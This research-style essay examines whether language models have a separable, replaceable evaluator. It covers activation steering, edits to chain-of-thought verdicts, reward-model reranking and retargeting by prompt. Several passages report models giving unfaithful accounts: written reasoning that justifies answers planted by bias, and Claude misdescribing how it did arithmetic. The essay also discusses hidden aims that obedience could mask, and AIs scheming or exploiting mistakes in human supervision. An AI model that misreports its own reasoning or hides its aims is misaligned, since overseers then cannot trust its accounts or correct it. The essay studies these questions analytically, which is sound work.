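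*The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) gives better evidence that a model uses its internal checks. The researchers found a direction that separates solved from unsolved states and added it to the activations in layers 24 to 36 to make the model act as if it had found a solution. They describe this as a side experiment and give selected examples but no success rate. They also found that disabling small groups of attention heads stopped the model from verifying its work. This links those heads to the check, but the experiment disabled the check rather than replacing its criterion.

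A proper score edit on correctness would work in both directions. Raising the signal after a wrong answer should make the model accept that answer, and lowering it after a right one should make the model reject it and try another. Higher accuracy would be the wrong test, because raising the signal doesn't make a wrong answer correct. To show that the evaluator is separable, researchers would also have to change what counts as a good answer, for instance by making a model trained only to find correct results prefer the shortest valid proof. None of these studies reports such a change.

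### Search in the written text

Written reasoning can show every step of a search. Suppose someone asks a model for a two-digit multiple of 7, greater than 30, whose digits add up to 10. The model might write that 49 is a multiple of 7 but its digits add up to 13, then try 91, note that 9 and 1 make 10, and answer 91. The text contains two candidates, a check on each and a choice that follows the checks. If the person asks for digits that add up to 12 instead, the same procedure leads to 84.

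This fits Beren Millidge's suggestion that search might form when a model writes something down and reads it back. Each pass may still use only amortized heuristics, with one learned mapping turning the problem into a plausible candidate and another turning that candidate into a verdict. The model searches by combining these steps over time, and it can continue for as long as it keeps writing.

However, the written reasoning may not show what determined the answer. Maar and colleagues cite research in which models that had been biased towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. In such cases the model has effectively settled on its answer already, so the written comparison doesn't select it.

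A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. But its features had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

A score edit is unusually easy when the model reasons in writing. An experimenter can interrupt the model after it tries 49, replace its verdict with "the digits add up to 10", and let it continue. If it answers 49, its choice depends on the written verdict. If it notices the error and carries on, it has another check that doesn't rely on that sentence. If it answers 91 without mentioning the edited verdict, that suggests the written check played little part. The experimenter can also write in a candidate that the model failed to propose, to check for the pruned searcher's problem.

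Written reasoning can therefore meet the first three criteria, provided that edits like these change the answer in the expected way. The fourth is harder to meet because the same network writes the candidates, the verdicts and the final choice, so retraining it to judge answers differently may also change which answers it proposes. The stated criterion is easy to replace by editing the prompt, but the mechanism that applies it is not separate from the rest of the network.

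### Ranking answers with a separate model

By contrast, engineers can replace the evaluator in a system that samples several answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. Zhang and colleagues describe related learned verifiers, which predict whether a solution is correct or which of two is better. The stopping rule they built from their probe is another outside evaluator, although it uses the language model's activations and would have to be retrained for a different model.

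| Feature | Written reasoning | Ranking by a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Appear one after another, and later ones can learn from earlier failures | Usually independent complete answers |
| Evaluator | The language model's own written checks | A separate network or program |
| Selection | The language model decides what to keep | Code returns the highest grade |
| Changing the criterion | Change the prompt or retrain the model | Replace the reward model |

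Replacing the reward model leaves the generator as it was, so the pruned searcher's problem returns. If an answer that satisfies the new criterion has probability p each time, the chance of getting at least one in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01, 16 samples include a suitable answer about 15% of the time, and 100 samples do about 63% of the time. With p = 0.0001, 100 samples include one only about 1% of the time, and it takes 10,000 samples to reach 63%.

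Engineers can combine the two methods by also putting the new criterion in the prompt, which makes suitable answers more common before the new reward model grades them. If the combined system succeeds, they can't credit the reward model without testing it and the prompt separately.

### Changing the goal in the prompt

In late 2024, people returned to the retargeting debate after OpenAI released its o-series, models that reason at length before they answer. In an online discussion, one commenter found it ironic that critics had dismissed internal search as inefficient, when researchers were now excited about using huge amounts of computation for something like "babble and prune", which means generating many candidates and discarding the weak ones. The commenter expected an easily replaced evaluator to do the pruning, either the model's own judgement, based on a target in the prompt, or an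 outside program such as a theorem prover. Changing that one compact element would then retarget the search.

Rohin Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget by changing the prompt or the evaluator function, but noted that a different prompt already "retargets" any chatbot. In his view, a system that gets better results by thinking longer does not necessarily have an explicitly represented goal that engineers can replace. He still seriously doubted that the first transformative AIs would have such a goal, and was uncertain about later superintelligence.

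His reservation was that people propose to retarget an AI's search because they fear it might be pursuing something other than what they asked for, and in that case they can't count on the prompt to fix it. He considered it plausible that changing the prompt would keep working all the way to superintelligence. If it did, he would conclude that alignment had turned out not to be a problem, and that AIs had never started scheming or exploiting systematic mistakes in human supervision. The other commenter also had a reservation, and expected many learned algorithms to be much messier than an easily retargeted search.

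Shah's reservation is a good reason not to treat obedience to a prompt as evidence of a separable evaluator. If a model has a hidden aim that following instructions happens to serve, it will follow a new instruction as competently as the old one while the aim stays the same. In the terms of Shah's exchange with Wentworth, the prompt may set a subgoal without changing the outermost call. The hidden aim would matter only in situations where obeying no longer served it, and ordinary tests of obedience might never include such a situation.

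Even if the model has no hidden aim, a new prompt may only select among habits learned for different instructions. The same confound affects any network that takes a goal as input. The prompt also changes every part of the process at once. If someone asks for a sad poem instead of a cheerful one, the model proposes different words from the start and may never compare options by how sad they are.

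An experimenter can test a model's evaluation separately from its generation by fixing the candidates. The model first writes 20 poems under an ordinary prompt. The experimenter then asks it to pick the best by an invented rule, such as one point for each word with a double letter and minus three for each comma. Training is unlikely to have given the model a stored response for this rule. If it picks well under many such rules, it can apply a new criterion to given candidates, and a program could use it as a replaceable evaluator.

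That still wouldn't show how the model chooses when nobody asks it to judge. It might write its next poem using learned heuristics, without this ability. To find out, researchers would have to locate the ability inside the network, change the criterion there while keeping the prompt fixed, and check whether the model's written judgments and unprompted choices both changed to match.
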